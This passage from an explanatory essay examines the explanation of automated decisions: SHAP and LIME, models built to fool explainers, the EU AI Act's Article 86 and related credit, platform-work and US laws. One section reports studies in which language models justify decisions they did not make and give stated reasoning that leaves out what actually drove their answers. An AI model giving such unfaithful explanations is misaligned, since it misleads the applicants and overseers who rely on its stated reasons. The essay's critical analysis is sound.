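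Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, used a similar example to defend the equal split. In their model, someone with both a fever and a cough has a disease risk of 80, while the average risk is 20. They asked 34 people online to divide the 60-point difference between the two symptoms, and an equal split was the most common answer. This is some evidence that SHAP's answer seems natural. But they told participants to divide the points and showed them the model's whole rule, which a refused customer normally hasn't seen.

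Their baseline was the average person rather than a healthy one. If the shop also used an average, and a quarter of its orders had each combination of flags, the baseline would be 25 points and each flag's share would fall from 50 to 37.5. Lundberg and colleagues also proposed a better tool for such cases, SHAP interaction values, which separate what factors do together from what each does alone. With a clean file as the baseline, this method assigns all 100 points to the combination of flags and none to either flag alone.

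### Methods that disagree

Real models contain many such combinations, so different methods often produce different reasons. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American companies, mostly in technology and finance. Twenty-one of them had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. One had seen two explanations, one in which a bankruptcy counted towards a loan refusal and one in which it counted against refusal.

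The team then compared six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, on data about criminal defendants, loan applicants, news articles and photographs. One model, a neural network, predicted reoffending from seven factors. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the factors that one method ranked high tended to rank low in the other for some defendants. Disagreement was generally worse on the loan data, which had 20 factors. However, LIME and SHAP largely agreed on the photographs.

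Krishna and colleagues also showed conflicting explanations to about 25 researchers and practitioners and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, people used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to choose.

Methods can disagree just because they measure different things, as they do with the two flags, so these figures do not mean that most explanations are false. According to *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022), eight popular methods all approximate the model near the person's data, but they define "near" and measure errors differently. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposed training models so that explanation methods agree about them. A lender would then not have to choose between conflicting explanations, but two methods can agree and still mislead the customer, for instance if both assign half the risk to each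 flag.

### Hiding the real reason

A company can design a model to mislead the programs used to explain its decisions. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built models that decided purely by race or gender, using data on American defendants, American communities and German borrowers. The models behaved differently on the artificial data that explanation programs generate. When the models used a single harmless factor as a decoy, LIME ranked that factor first in at least 91% of cases on every dataset. The method worked less well against SHAP but still hid the real factor in 67% to 100% of cases.

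This laboratory demonstration is not evidence that any lender has done the same. The models still discriminated against most of the real people in the data, so a regulator who compared the actual decisions for men and women would have noticed the discrimination that the explanations hid. Researchers have since proposed defences, including *SHLIME* (2025), but a customer cannot tell from a letter whether the lender uses one.

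### When the explainer has something to lose

A lender can get a convenient explanation without cheating, because it chooses the explanation method, the settings and the comparison data. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, distinguish between people who want to improve a model and people who are in dispute over it. LIME's inventors, for example, used their explanation method to test a program that sorted online posts about Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy, and found that it relied on irrelevant words such as "Posting". A developer would be glad to know this, but a bank that expects a discrimination claim has little reason to reveal a similar flaw.

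This gives the bank a lot of freedom. In a set of German loan data, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each person. In a constructed example with two groups of people, changing SHAP's comparison data from one group to everyone moved almost all of the importance from one factor to another. American rules give lenders similar freedom in choosing principal reasons. Barocas and colleagues noted in 2019 that it was unclear whether lenders used the calculations in the official commentary.

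Bordt and colleagues conclude that a complex model generally has no unique true reason for a decision, so an outsider cannot show that the bank picked the wrong one. This is convincing as a claim about how to rank reasons, but a stated reason can still be false. The model performed a particular calculation on the applicant's data, and if it did not use her income, the bank cannot truthfully blame her income for the decision. The CJEU's phrase "the procedure and principles actually applied" rules out false statements like this, but gives much less help in choosing among many true ones.

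Someone with access to the model can at least alter the factor named in the letter and see whether the output changes. Bordt and colleagues argue that an examiner with this access should ignore the company's explanations and test the model's decisions directly. They are probably right when the goal is to find discrimination among thousands of applicants. But a refused applicant wants to know about one decision and cannot run the model.

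### Equally accurate models with different reasons

Even a faithful explanation depends on which model the company happened to choose. Suppose one lender's model gives lower scores to people who recently moved house, and another's gives lower scores to people who recently changed jobs. Many people do both at once, so the two models might predict defaults equally well. Both lenders refuse an applicant who has just moved for a new job. The first lender's letter accurately gives her move as the reason, and the second's accurately gives her change of job.

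Bordt and colleagues found similar differences in real data. On a diabetes dataset, two kinds of model made the same prediction 94% of the time, but SHAP gave different explanations for a patient on whom they agreed. On the German loan data, they used one model to generate counterfactuals for a typical applicant, and fewer than half also worked for a second model. These are single illustrations, so they do not show how common the problem is.

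An applicant could reasonably call a reason arbitrary if an equally accurate model would have given her a different reason. The right to an explanation does not protect her against this, because it covers only the model that the lender used. Following one lender's advice may also not help her when she applies to another.

### What researchers have found since

Most of these experiments date from 2019 to 2022 and used small datasets. Recent mathematical work supports their negative findings about complex models but also offers a partial remedy. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025, revised November 2026), Günther, Szabados and colleagues start from the modest requirement that an explanation should tell the applicant more about how the model treats other cases than she could work out from the refusal alone. For example, she might want to know whether she would pass with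 slightly more savings than the counterfactual specifies.

They proved that SHAP fails this requirement for decision trees of unlimited depth, meaning trees that can apply any number of tests before reaching a result. Counterfactuals from an ordinary search fail it too. A model of unlimited complexity can fit the explanation exactly and still give any result for the next case. Collecting explanations from other applicants does not help, however many there are. The proof assumes that the lender is honest and the program calculates everything perfectly.

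Both methods meet the requirement if the applicant knows that the tree can contain only a limited number of questions. A counterfactual also meets it, even for a complex model, if the lender can guarantee that no smaller change would lead to approval. The applicant then knows that the model refuses everyone who differs from her by less than the counterfactual does. However, the search programs that companies use do not provide this guarantee.

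The proof concerns what an applicant can conclude with certainty in the worst case. Real lending models have limited depth and are probably less erratic than that. When FinRegLab and Stanford researchers tested explanation tools on lending models in 2022, some tools did well even on complex models. So lenders' explanations may often be right, but an applicant cannot safely rely on them unless the lender also tells her how far they apply. Günther and colleagues suggest including such information in the explanation, such as how complex or stable the model is.

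State and colleagues asked legal experts whether SHAP and similar explanations comply with the GDPR, and the experts gave mixed answers.

### Reasons written by a language model

Companies can now have a language model write the reasons. If it only turns SHAP scores into sentences, someone can check the sentences against the scores. Checking is harder if the language model also read the application and made the decision, because its explanation is more generated text and may not match whatever produced the decision.

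Language models can also justify decisions they did not make. In *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models*, Veldanda (2026) told five models what the decision was and asked them only to explain it. When asked, the models also justified the opposite decision in the same scenario. A company that uses one system to decide and a language model to write the letter explaining the decision could get equally fluent reasons for either result.

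Veldanda mainly examined whether the explanations differed between demographic groups. The study used 80 scenarios about hiring, medical triage, credit and legal judgments. Each had two versions that differed only in the person's name or another sign of their group, which made 400 pairs of explanations across the five models. The explanations in a pair differed in length by a mean of 30 words and a median of 13.5. The mean difference ranged from about 13 words for Llama 3.3 to 74 for Qwen3.

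Veldanda reports statistically significant disparities on all eight measures, including length, tone and reading level, but the test was weak. It checked only whether the differences were greater than zero, regardless of which group scored higher, and this is true of almost any two texts that are not identical. The study also did not compare two names from the same group, which would have shown how much the explanations vary when the group stays the same.

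The results that take direction into account are more useful but much less dramatic. Explanations about women were on average 17 words longer than those about men. Explanations about Muslims made fewer distinct points than those about Christians in 62% of pairs, but this comparison used only eight scenarios. Differences by race and age were not significant.

Veldanda then told two of the models to ignore personal characteristics. This did not significantly reduce the differences in length or tone. It did make the explanations for different groups change by more similar amounts when the decision changed, but Veldanda says they may have become equally generic for everyone. A company that uses such an instruction to treat all applicants alike could end up with standard text again.

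Other researchers have tested whether a language model's stated reasoning matches what drove its answer. Veldanda cites experiments by Turpin and colleagues in which models gave answers that followed a stereotype, then often explained those answers without mentioning the feature that had influenced them. Lanham and colleagues tested whether models depended on the reasoning they wrote out before answering. The results varied by task, and larger models often depended less on that reasoning. Both studies show that stated reasoning can differ from what drove the answer, but they date from 2023 and don't measure how common this is in current models.

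A lender could run a similar test on its own system by changing one fact in a set of applications, such as the postcode, and running them again several times. If the decisions change but the letters never mention the postcode, the letters are leaving out a real reason.

### People rationalise too

It seems reasonable to expect more of software than of people when they explain a decision, because software can be run again on the same application with a different name. A defender of automated explanations could reply that people are no better at giving their real reasons. A loan officer who dislikes an applicant may sincerely blame her short credit history, and nobody can make the officer decide again with a different name on the form.

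People who repeatedly explain themselves to the same customers also have a reason to be accurate, because those customers stop trusting them when they are wrong. Bordt and colleagues point out that this incentive is missing when the exchange happens only once, as it usually does with a refused applicant.

Bordt and colleagues quote Hildebrandt, who argues that data protection law requires "the justification of such decision-making" rather than an account of how the system works. On this view, a bank has to give grounds that support refusing a loan, whatever actually led the model or the loan officer to refuse it. This sets a useful minimum, but a bank that had discriminated could also supply respectable grounds afterwards. Hildebrandt's view also fits poorly with the CJEU's demand for an account of what the company actually did.

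A stated reason still commits the company to a claim that others can check. If a bank says it rejected an applicant because of two late payments in March, she can produce statements showing that she paid on time. The bank must then reconsider or give another reason, and giving another would cast doubt on the first. A regulator can also look for applicants whom the bank accepted despite the same late payments. None of this is possible if the bank writes only that she did not meet its criteria.

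A bank could still protect itself by naming a fact that is true but made no difference. To detect this, a regulator could have the bank change that fact in the applicant's file and run the model again. If the decision stays the same, the bank's letter either gave a fact that did not matter or left out another reason that was enough for a refusal. In the two-flag case, the 100 points should disappear once the shop clears either flag.

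## What do the EU AI Act and other new rules add?

Under the GDPR, a company may have to explain very little if it shows that an employee really made the decision. Article 86 of the EU's 2024 AI Act gives some people a right to an explanation even then. The European Parliament added it late in the negotiations, and neither the Commission's draft nor the member states' version had anything like it. *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO* (Wendehorst and Dorffner, 2025), a legal opinion for an Austrian ministry, calls it the only true individual right in the Act.

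### Article 86, phrase by phrase

The right belongs to "any affected person" subject to a decision with legal or similarly significant effects, according to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 86*. The person must consider that the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Because the wording is "they consider", people should not have to prove the harm before they have seen the reasons. Most legal commentators think only unfavourable decisions count, so someone who got the loan she asked for would have no claim.

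The right to an explanation in Article 86 covers only decisions based on a high-risk AI system listed in the Act's Annex III. The list includes software for hiring, promotion and dismissal, school admissions and exam marking, public benefits, credit scoring, and the pricing of life and health insurance. It leaves out home insurance, so the insurers that customers in five countries wrote to would not have to give an explanation under Article 86. It also leaves out software that detects financial fraud. Safety components in critical infrastructure, such as power grids, are on the list but are exempt from the right to an explanation.

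Some simple models may fall outside the Act. The Act defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to produce an output. A scoring table that people wrote by hand may not meet this definition, although the GDPR would still apply to it.

Providers, the companies that develop these systems, can also declare that a listed system is not high-risk because it does not materially influence decisions. Wendehorst and Dorffner think such a declaration rules out Article 86, but that a company using a high-risk system cannot avoid the article by claiming it used the system only in a minor way. Providers cannot exempt a listed system that profiles people, because it always counts as high-risk.

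The duty falls on the "deployer", the company or public body that uses the system. This makes sense in hiring, where only the employer may know, for example, that it interviewed the top twenty candidates and ignored the rest. It works less well for credit if a bureau runs the scoring software and sends the lender only a number. The bureau then uses the system but the lender makes the decision, so each could argue that the duty falls on the other. The CJEU closed a similar gap in the GDPR by treating the score itself as a decision, but it has not ruled on whether the same reasoning applies to the AI Act.

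The Act's right to an explanation applies only if the deployer decided "on the basis of the output". Recital 171 narrows this to decisions based mainly on the output. Wendehorst and Dorffner read the phrase more broadly, as covering any use that could substantially influence the result. They reason that the CJEU's SCHUFA ruling had already widened the GDPR, so the article would add nothing on the narrow reading, and legislators cannot have meant that. This argument is not very strong, because the Parliament proposed the article six months before the ruling and could not have known how much of it would become redundant. A job applicant whose recruiter gave the software's ranking a third of the weight would probably have a right to an explanation on the broad reading but not on the recital's.

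The deployer must then give "clear and meaningful explanations" of two things, one of which is the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure. An employer, for example, would have to say whether software screened out the application, ranked it, or produced a score that a recruiter weighed with other evidence. If the Act covered home insurance, the Polish insurer that described its software as "auxiliary" would have to say what the software did.

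The Act also requires an explanation of "the main elements of the decision taken", which is a much less clear requirement. An employer could write, "We rejected your application after automated screening and a review by our recruitment team." This arguably describes the decision's main elements, but it is a standard answer. On a more demanding reading, the employer must name the factors that counted most, much as American lenders must. Under Recital 171, the explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights, which supports this reading.

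The phrase also refers to the decision, not just to the software's output. Suppose software ranks an applicant fifteenth out of 200 and the recruiter then turns her down because of her salary expectations. An explanation of the ranking would be accurate but would leave out why the recruiter rejected her. The employer should have to give the recruiter's reason too.

People have to ask for the explanation, but Wendehorst and Dorffner think they can ask in any form, even orally. A company with no reliable way to receive requests breaches Article 86, and that would include the German insurer whose published email address nobody checked. Article 86 sets no deadline for answering, whereas the GDPR normally gives companies a month.

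### When the GDPR comes first

Article 86 applies only to the extent that other EU law does not already provide the same right, so the CJEU's ruling in CK's case reduced what it adds. Radtke, in *Right to explanation*, argues that the AI Act and the GDPR cover almost the same decisions and that the GDPR already requires a comprehensive explanation, so Article 86 mainly adds an explanation of the AI system's role. He thinks this could still be useful when several AI systems interact, for instance to someone who wants to bring a product liability claim. *Déjà vu?* (2025), which compares the two provisions, concludes more favourably that Article 86 gives people complementary protection.

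Radtke seems to underrate the cases in which a human really takes part, which fall outside the GDPR's firm duty. For a rejected job applicant, the two laws would probably divide the work like this:

| How the employer decided | GDPR explanation | Article 86 explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Software rejected her on its own | Yes | Only what the GDPR does not already give, such as the software's role |
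| A recruiter approved the software's choice without looking | Yes, because the human was nominal | The same |
| A recruiter read her application but relied mainly on the ranking | Probably not | Yes |
| A recruiter saw the ranking but decided on other grounds | No | Probably not |

The third row shows what the AI Act adds. The company can no longer end the discussion by showing that its recruiter was competent and attentive. But, as the last row shows, it can still avoid explaining the decision, because the applicant cannot see how much the ranking influenced the recruiter.

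### What the deployer and the applicant need to know

An employer that buys hiring software may be unable to explain its results. Article 13 of the Act addresses this by requiring providers of high-risk systems to supply instructions and make the systems interpretable to deployers, such as the employer. Where applicable, the instructions must describe any features that help explain the system's output. Before buying, an employer could ask whether the software can show which factors affected a particular ranking.

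The words "where applicable" weaken this requirement considerably. A provider whose system has no such features might say so and still comply, but it would then have to show in some other way that deployers can interpret the output. Article 13 also does not require the provider to check that an explanation is faithful. If the software's built-in explanations come from SHAP, the employer will pass on SHAP's output with all its limitations.

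The applicant may not even know that software was involved. Article 26(11) requires deployers to tell people, without being asked, when they use a listed high-risk system to make or help make decisions about them. This duty is broader than Article 86 because it applies regardless of how much the system influenced the result or how serious the effects were.

A company can undermine the right to an explanation by ignoring this duty. Wendehorst and Dorffner suggest that a company should have to give some account of how it decided if there are objective signs that it used AI, including how common AI is in its industry. This would help applicants to large employers, many of which probably use such software, but the proposal is not part of the Act.

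### Has Article 86 started to apply?

In July 2026 the EU postponed most of the duties for high-risk systems because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, moved the start of Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and the amendment neither changed nor postponed it. The law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* warns businesses against assuming a blanket extension. On the face of the text, the dates are:

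| Provision | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Article 86, right to an explanation | 2 August 2026 |
| Articles 6, 13 and 26, for the uses listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| The same articles, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

Unfortunately, people can ask for an explanation sixteen months before companies have to tell them that AI was used in the decision, or providers have to give companies the instructions they need to answer. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the amendment did not change the wording of Articles 13 and 26, so these duties should be the same when they take effect.

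A company that does not want to explain a decision could argue that Article 86 has no effect yet, because Article 6, which classifies the systems listed in Annex III as high-risk, does not apply until December 2027. On this reading, no system counts as high-risk until then. The counterargument is that Article 86 refers directly to the Annex III list, and that legislators could easily have postponed the right if they had wanted to.

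Companies have another argument that is more likely to succeed. Under the amended Article 111(2), the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems that were on the market before the new dates only if those systems later undergo "significant changes in their designs". Operators include deployers, and the Bavarian business association vbw also tells its members in its *Handlungshilfe zum Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) that the transitional rule covers deployers. Every hiring or scoring system now in use reached the market before the new date for such systems, December 2027. Read literally, the rule would excuse all their deployers from Article 86 for longer than the sixteen-month delay, and a bank that never significantly redesigned its scoring model would never owe an explanation under the Act.

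The European Union's official reasons for the amendment make the exemption even wider. If a provider sold one copy of a system before the deadline, later copies of the same type and model also qualify as long as the design stays the same. An employer that buys hiring software in 2029 could therefore be exempt because another customer bought the same software in 2027. The exemption is only temporary for systems intended for public authorities, whose providers and deployers must comply by August 2030.

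However, the official reasons for the exemption concern the extra time that providers need and the cost of new certification, which have little to do with telling a rejected applicant why she was rejected. A court could therefore decide that the exemption was meant for product requirements and does not affect individual rights. But the exemption expressly preserves the Act's ban on certain AI practices and does not mention Article 86, so the wording favours the companies. As with the GDPR, the first disputes under Article 86 will probably be about whether it applies rather than what an explanation must contain.

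No published court ruling or regulator's decision appears to have applied Article 86 so far. People who want to complain may also have trouble finding the right authority. When the amendment came out, only a few countries, including Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia and Lithuania, had told the Commission which authority would be their contact point for the Act, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). The Commission's guidelines on which systems count as high-risk were still in draft.

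### Weak penalties

The Act sets fines of up to 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaches of certain articles, including Article 26 but not Article 86. Member states must still provide effective penalties for breaching Article 86, but these can be warnings or other measures instead of fines. Once Article 26(11) applies, a company that conceals its use of AI and refuses to explain its decision could be fined up to these amounts for the concealment.

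The July amendment created an exception by letting the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises certain AI systems, fine companies under its authority for breaching any applicable provision of the Act, including those not on the list. The Office supervises most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, but it supervises deployers only if they belong to the provider's corporate group. An AI developer that used its own software to hire staff could therefore be fined for a poor explanation under rules that would not apply to an ordinary employer.

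Individuals will find it hard to get compensation. Wendehorst and Dorffner give the example of a credit check under Austrian law. To recover a financial loss, the applicant would have to show that the bank had not properly explained its refusal, that this stopped her from challenging it, and that the challenge would have succeeded. She can hardly show that the challenge would have succeeded without the reasons she never received. They recommend that Austria also allow compensation for non-financial harm.

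Free or cheap conciliation would suit such disputes better than a lawsuit, but Austria's consumer conciliation bodies require a contract between the two sides. They are therefore open to a customer who disputes the interest rate on her loan, but not to an applicant whom the bank refused.

### Loans

The new Consumer Credit Directive, which EU countries had to apply from 20 November 2026, closes more loopholes for borrowers than the AI Act does. If a lender's creditworthiness check involves automated processing of personal data, Article 18 lets the applicant ask for human intervention, including a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment. The explanation covers the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. The applicant can also give their own view and ask for a review.

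Because the rule says "involves", the lender has to explain even if an employee made the final decision, and the applicant does not have to show that the refusal affected her seriously. The lender is also responsible for the explanation when the score came from a bureau. When it refuses her, it must tell her that it used automated processing and how she can contest the result, so she does not need to know her rights under the GDPR beforehand.

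The directive also limits the possible reasons for a lender's decision. Lenders must base the assessment on relevant and accurate information about income, expenses and other financial circumstances. They may not use data from social networks or sensitive data such as health records. An explanation that named an applicant's online friends would therefore show that the lender had broken the law.

But the directive does not require lenders to state the pass mark or what would have changed the result, and a lender could try to satisfy it with a general description of its scoring. It also covers only consumer credit, and mortgages come under separate rules. CK's phone contract was not a loan, so she would still have to rely on the GDPR. Wendehorst and Dorffner expect Austria's version of the directive to cover most deferred payments, so it may help shoppers who are refused payment by invoice.

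Germany now also requires credit bureaus such as SCHUFA to disclose the strongest influences on a consumer's score. This duty, in section 37a of the data protection act, took effect on the same day as the directive. It brings German law close to the American duty to list a score's key factors, and a list of everything the bureau considered should no longer be enough. But like the American list, the disclosure explains the score and not necessarily the refusal. SCHUFA's points table already gives consumers more information, so the section probably matters most for bureaus that keep their formulas secret.

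Together, these rules mean that Article 86 adds little for ordinary loans, since it applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. It will probably be most useful in hiring, education and public benefits, if courts let it apply.

### Work through an app

The Platform Work Directive, which member states had to put into national law by 2 December 2026, has the most detailed duty to explain. Dirutigliano and Baldini (2025) point out in *The Right to Explanation* that Article 11 combines an explanation with human review. Workers can ask for an explanation of any decision that an automated system took or supported, and the platform must give them a contact person to discuss the facts and reasons with.

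Platforms must explain their most serious decisions to workers without being asked. A platform that restricts, suspends or closes a worker's account, or refuses to pay for work, must give written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect. A worker who asks for a review must get a precise, substantiated written reply within two weeks. If the decision violated the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or pay compensation.

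The directive also requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or close an account. Under the GDPR, a platform can have fewer duties to drivers if people genuinely review its decisions, but the directive requires written reasons either way. Its deadlines matter almost as much, given how long Uber's drivers waited.

A platform could still send every suspended driver the same sentence about "suspicious activity". A review would force it to be more precise, but only for drivers who request one. The directive also covers only work organised through digital platforms, so a warehouse worker whose shifts depend on similar software must rely on the GDPR or Article 86. Directives generally bind governments, not companies, so a driver in a country that missed the deadline usually cannot enforce the directive against the platform.

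### The GDPR itself may change

The July amendment covered only the AI part of the Digital Omnibus. In *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the German security firm usd expects agreement on the rest, including the changes to the GDPR, in the first half of 2027.

The Commission's original proposal would let a company use the contract exception in Article 22 even if a human could have made the decision. More decisions could then be fully automated, but this would not necessarily mean fewer explanations. A company that now keeps a human reviewer to stay outside Article 22 might drop the reviewer and accept the duty to explain its decisions.

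The proposal on access requests could do more harm. It would let companies refuse requests, or charge for them, if people abuse the right for purposes other than protecting their data. An applicant who has been turned down often wants the reasons so that she can negotiate or sue. Neither change is law yet. If the final text keeps this one, some companies will probably treat such requests as abuse, though it is hard to predict how often courts would agree.

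### California, Colorado and the UK

| Place | Loophole it closes | Loophole it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| California | A nominal reviewer does not make a decision human | A real reviewer ends the duty |
| Colorado | A refused bank customer can see the data the AI used | Data alone do not show what counted most |
| UK | Companies must inform people about significant automated decisions | The new safeguards do not expressly require reasons |

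California's privacy regulator adopted rules in 2025 that cover automated decisions about jobs, housing, education, health care and financial services. Businesses have until January 2027 to comply. People can ask how the software processed their information to produce its output, and what part that output played in the decision. An employee counts as involved in the decision only if they know how to interpret the output, consider it with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the result. Uber's reviewers in the Amsterdam case would have had difficulty meeting these conditions.

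If the employee passes that test, the Californian right no longer applies, but Article 86 still would. Businesses may also withhold trade secrets. California's privacy law exempts much of the data that federal financial privacy and credit reporting laws cover, so many people refused loans will have to rely on their adverse action notices.

Colorado's broad AI law, passed in 2024 and since amended, originally required companies to state the principal reasons for an unfavourable decision and how far AI had contributed. From January 2027, refused bank customers will have the right to see and correct the AI system's data, which should work well alongside federal law. A customer who learns from the federal notice that recent credit enquiries counted against her can then check the data to see whether the bank counted somebody else's enquiries as hers.

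The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed limits on automated decisions, but companies must still tell people about significant ones and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A decision counts as automated if no human was meaningfully involved, and companies must consider how much it relied on profiling when they assess that involvement. This makes it harder for companies to avoid these duties by adding a token reviewer.

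The Act does not explicitly require the information to include reasons. Britain has kept the GDPR's phrase about the logic involved, but its courts do not have to follow the CJEU's 2025 reading of it, so a British company could still argue that a general description is enough. Ministers can also make regulations about what counts as meaningful human involvement, so they could widen or narrow the duty without a new Act.

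## Why do standard answers persist, and what would replace them?

Giving a specific reason takes time because the company has to look at the individual case. The reason may also expose an error or discrimination, show people how to get round a control, or help a competitor copy the model. A standard answer avoids most of these risks, and the people who receive one rarely complain.

The table compares the yearly costs for a lender that gets 1,000 requests for an explanation. All the figures are invented except the fine, which is the same size as the one in Berlin. For uncertain events, the table multiplies the cost by the probability.

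| Yearly cost (invented figures) | Standard answer | Specific reason |
|---|---|---|
| Staff time | €2 each: €2,000 | €30 each: €30,000 |
| Complaints to the regulator, €2,000 each | 5: €10,000 | 1: €2,000 |
| Errors that people find, €200 each to correct | None | 20: €4,000 |
| Discrimination claim, €200,000 | None | 5% chance: €10,000 |
| Gaming and lost secrets | None | €5,000 |
| Fine, €300,000 | 1% chance: €3,000 | None |
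| Total | €15,000 | €51,000 |

Here, specific reasons cost the lender more than three times as much as standard text. To make the costs equal, regulators would have to raise the chance of a fine from 1% to 13% a year, or raise the fine itself to €3.9 million. The two German fines for inadequate explanations were far below €3.9 million, and such fines are rare.

Staff time is the largest cost and probably the easiest to cut. If the lender's software recorded its reasons at the time of each decision, a specific letter might cost €3, and the gap would fall from €36,000 to €9,000. If the 20 people with wrong data then became customers worth €450 each, the gap would disappear. But a lender that sends only standard answers never learns that it has turned these people away.

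The risk of a discrimination claim gives the lender a reason to be vague. It is odd to count that risk as a drawback of explaining, though, since exposing discrimination is one purpose of the duty.

Nobody appears to have measured these costs in real companies, so the table only illustrates the incentive. The Berlin authority found that the bank had designed its answering process deliberately, which is some evidence that companies respond to this incentive.

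### Where companies have a point

Some controls stop working when people know about them. Suppose a shop blocks orders above €500 that go to a new address. If it explains this to everyone it blocks, thieves will place orders for €490. A lender that counts late payments risks much less by explaining its rule, because the main way to benefit from knowing it is to pay on time.

So the case for secrecy is strong when people can easily avoid a rule without becoming any less risky, and weak otherwise. Lufthansa's refusal to describe how it screens payments is easier to defend than an insurer's refusal to describe its tariff. Even the shop could tell an honest customer that the delivery address caused the problem, and offer another way to prove her identity, without revealing the €500 limit.

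Uniform wording also has advantages. If a lender refuses 400 people because of unpaid debts, the same sentence is true for all of them. Lawyers can check it once, and the lender can test whether customers understand it. When employees write their own replies, two customers can get very different explanations of the same calculation, as happened at one German insurer. American reason codes are stock phrases, but they are not standard answers in the sense meant here, because the applicant's data determine which ones the lender prints.

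### Procedures that pass for compliance

American civil rights law forbids employers to discriminate but does not spell out how to comply. Employers responded with grievance procedures, equal opportunity offices and diversity training. Edelman (2016), a sociologist of law, argued in *Working Law* that judges came to treat these measures as proof of compliance, whether or not they prevented discrimination, and that employers thus helped decide what the law meant.

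*When organizations rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) examined 1,024 federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. Judges increasingly inferred from the mere presence of the right procedures that an employer had not discriminated. They were most likely to do so when the employee had little power, or when the case depended on something the judges could not observe.

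A follow-up study, *When "Best Practices" Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015), examined how judges' deference to employers' procedures related to who won. It counted a judge as deferring to a procedure if the judge relied on it without examining whether it was adequate. District court judges did this in 20% to 30% of opinions in the 1970s and 1980s and in over 35% by 1999. Each procedure a judge deferred to was associated with a drop of about two thirds in the employee's odds of winning at least part of the case. That was almost as large as the drop of about 70% when the judge had examined the procedure and found it adequate.

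Some judges may have decided for the employer first and cited the procedure afterwards. That does not seem to be the whole explanation, because the pattern also held in a type of ruling where judges are not allowed to draw inferences in the employer's favour. Krieger and colleagues also cite research showing that some procedures work, especially hiring and promotion targets that someone holds the employer accountable for meeting.

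In *Privacy Law's False Promise*, Waldman (2020) applied the theory to privacy law, drawing on interviews and demonstrations of compliance software. Eleven of 13 compliance professionals agreed with an executive who said, "we document everything so we have a log when someone comes after us". The examples of regulators deferring to companies are American, and Waldman concedes that it was still difficult to assess how far the theory held for privacy law.

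Companies that explain automated decisions behave much as the theory predicts. The GDPR's phrase "meaningful information about the logic involved" was vague enough that companies could decide what it meant, and many responded with their privacy policy. Some employ reviewers who approve whatever the software proposes. The American car lenders had processes for selecting reasons but had not checked that the reasons were accurate.

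Courts and regulators have not always accepted standard answers, though Vienna's city council accepted the scoring firm's answer to CK. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026) reports that courts have not generally insisted on a detailed account of how a result was reached, and that the Amsterdam Court of Appeal required only the overall weights of the factors. But the same court examined Uber's human review and found it largely symbolic. The Berlin authority rejected the bank's general remarks, and the CJEU required an explanation of the procedure "actually applied".

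The clearest example of deference is American: the protection that Regulation B gives lenders for using its sample form properly.

It may be too early to judge the European courts, because American judges' deference grew over decades and the GDPR has applied only since 2018. The finding about what judges cannot observe is a bad sign, because they also cannot see what drove a model's output. A judge who would reject a template might accept a list of factors from well-known explanation software without asking whether anyone had tested it.

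### Using models that people can read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin would avoid the problem by using models that people can interpret. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she argued that if a second program explains a model, its explanations must be wrong in some cases, because if they always matched the model, nobody would need the model. She suggested that companies should not use an opaque model for some serious decisions if an interpretable one performs equally well.

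Rudin's best-known evidence concerns COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. Her team found a short set of rules that was about as accurate as COMPAS on data from Florida. The rules predict a new arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. A defendant can check a prediction in seconds and see that his age and sex count against him.

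This result does not show that simple models always do as well, and a lender might lose money on even a small drop in accuracy. Rudin's proposal allows for that, because it applies only if an equally good interpretable model exists. But a company that profits from keeping its model secret has little reason to look hard for one. She also proposed a milder rule requiring a company that introduces an opaque model to report how accurate interpretable ones were. That would at least let a regulator see how much accuracy the company had gained by using the opaque model.

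An interpretable model also does not guarantee that customers receive specific reasons, though it makes those reasons easier to produce and check. Górski cites research in which banks tended to choose simpler models that were accurate enough and that their staff could interpret. The banks used this ability mainly to improve the models, not to inform customers. SCHUFA likewise sent general replies to some consumers after publishing its points.

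### Evidence that the decision was wrong

Someone who wants to overturn a decision may need more than an explanation of it. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) distinguishes contesting a decision from changing one's circumstances to get a better result. An applicant who contests a loan refusal believes she would have repaid the loan, so she has to show that the lender misjudged her.

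They prove that common explanation methods cannot show this, even when combined with sound common sense. Suppose a bank refuses an applicant with €4,000 in savings and tells her that €4,010 would have been enough. She objects that €10 should make no difference. If she is right, the bank's model must be wrong about either her or an applicant with €4,010, but the mistake could be accepting the other applicant, in which case refusing her was correct.

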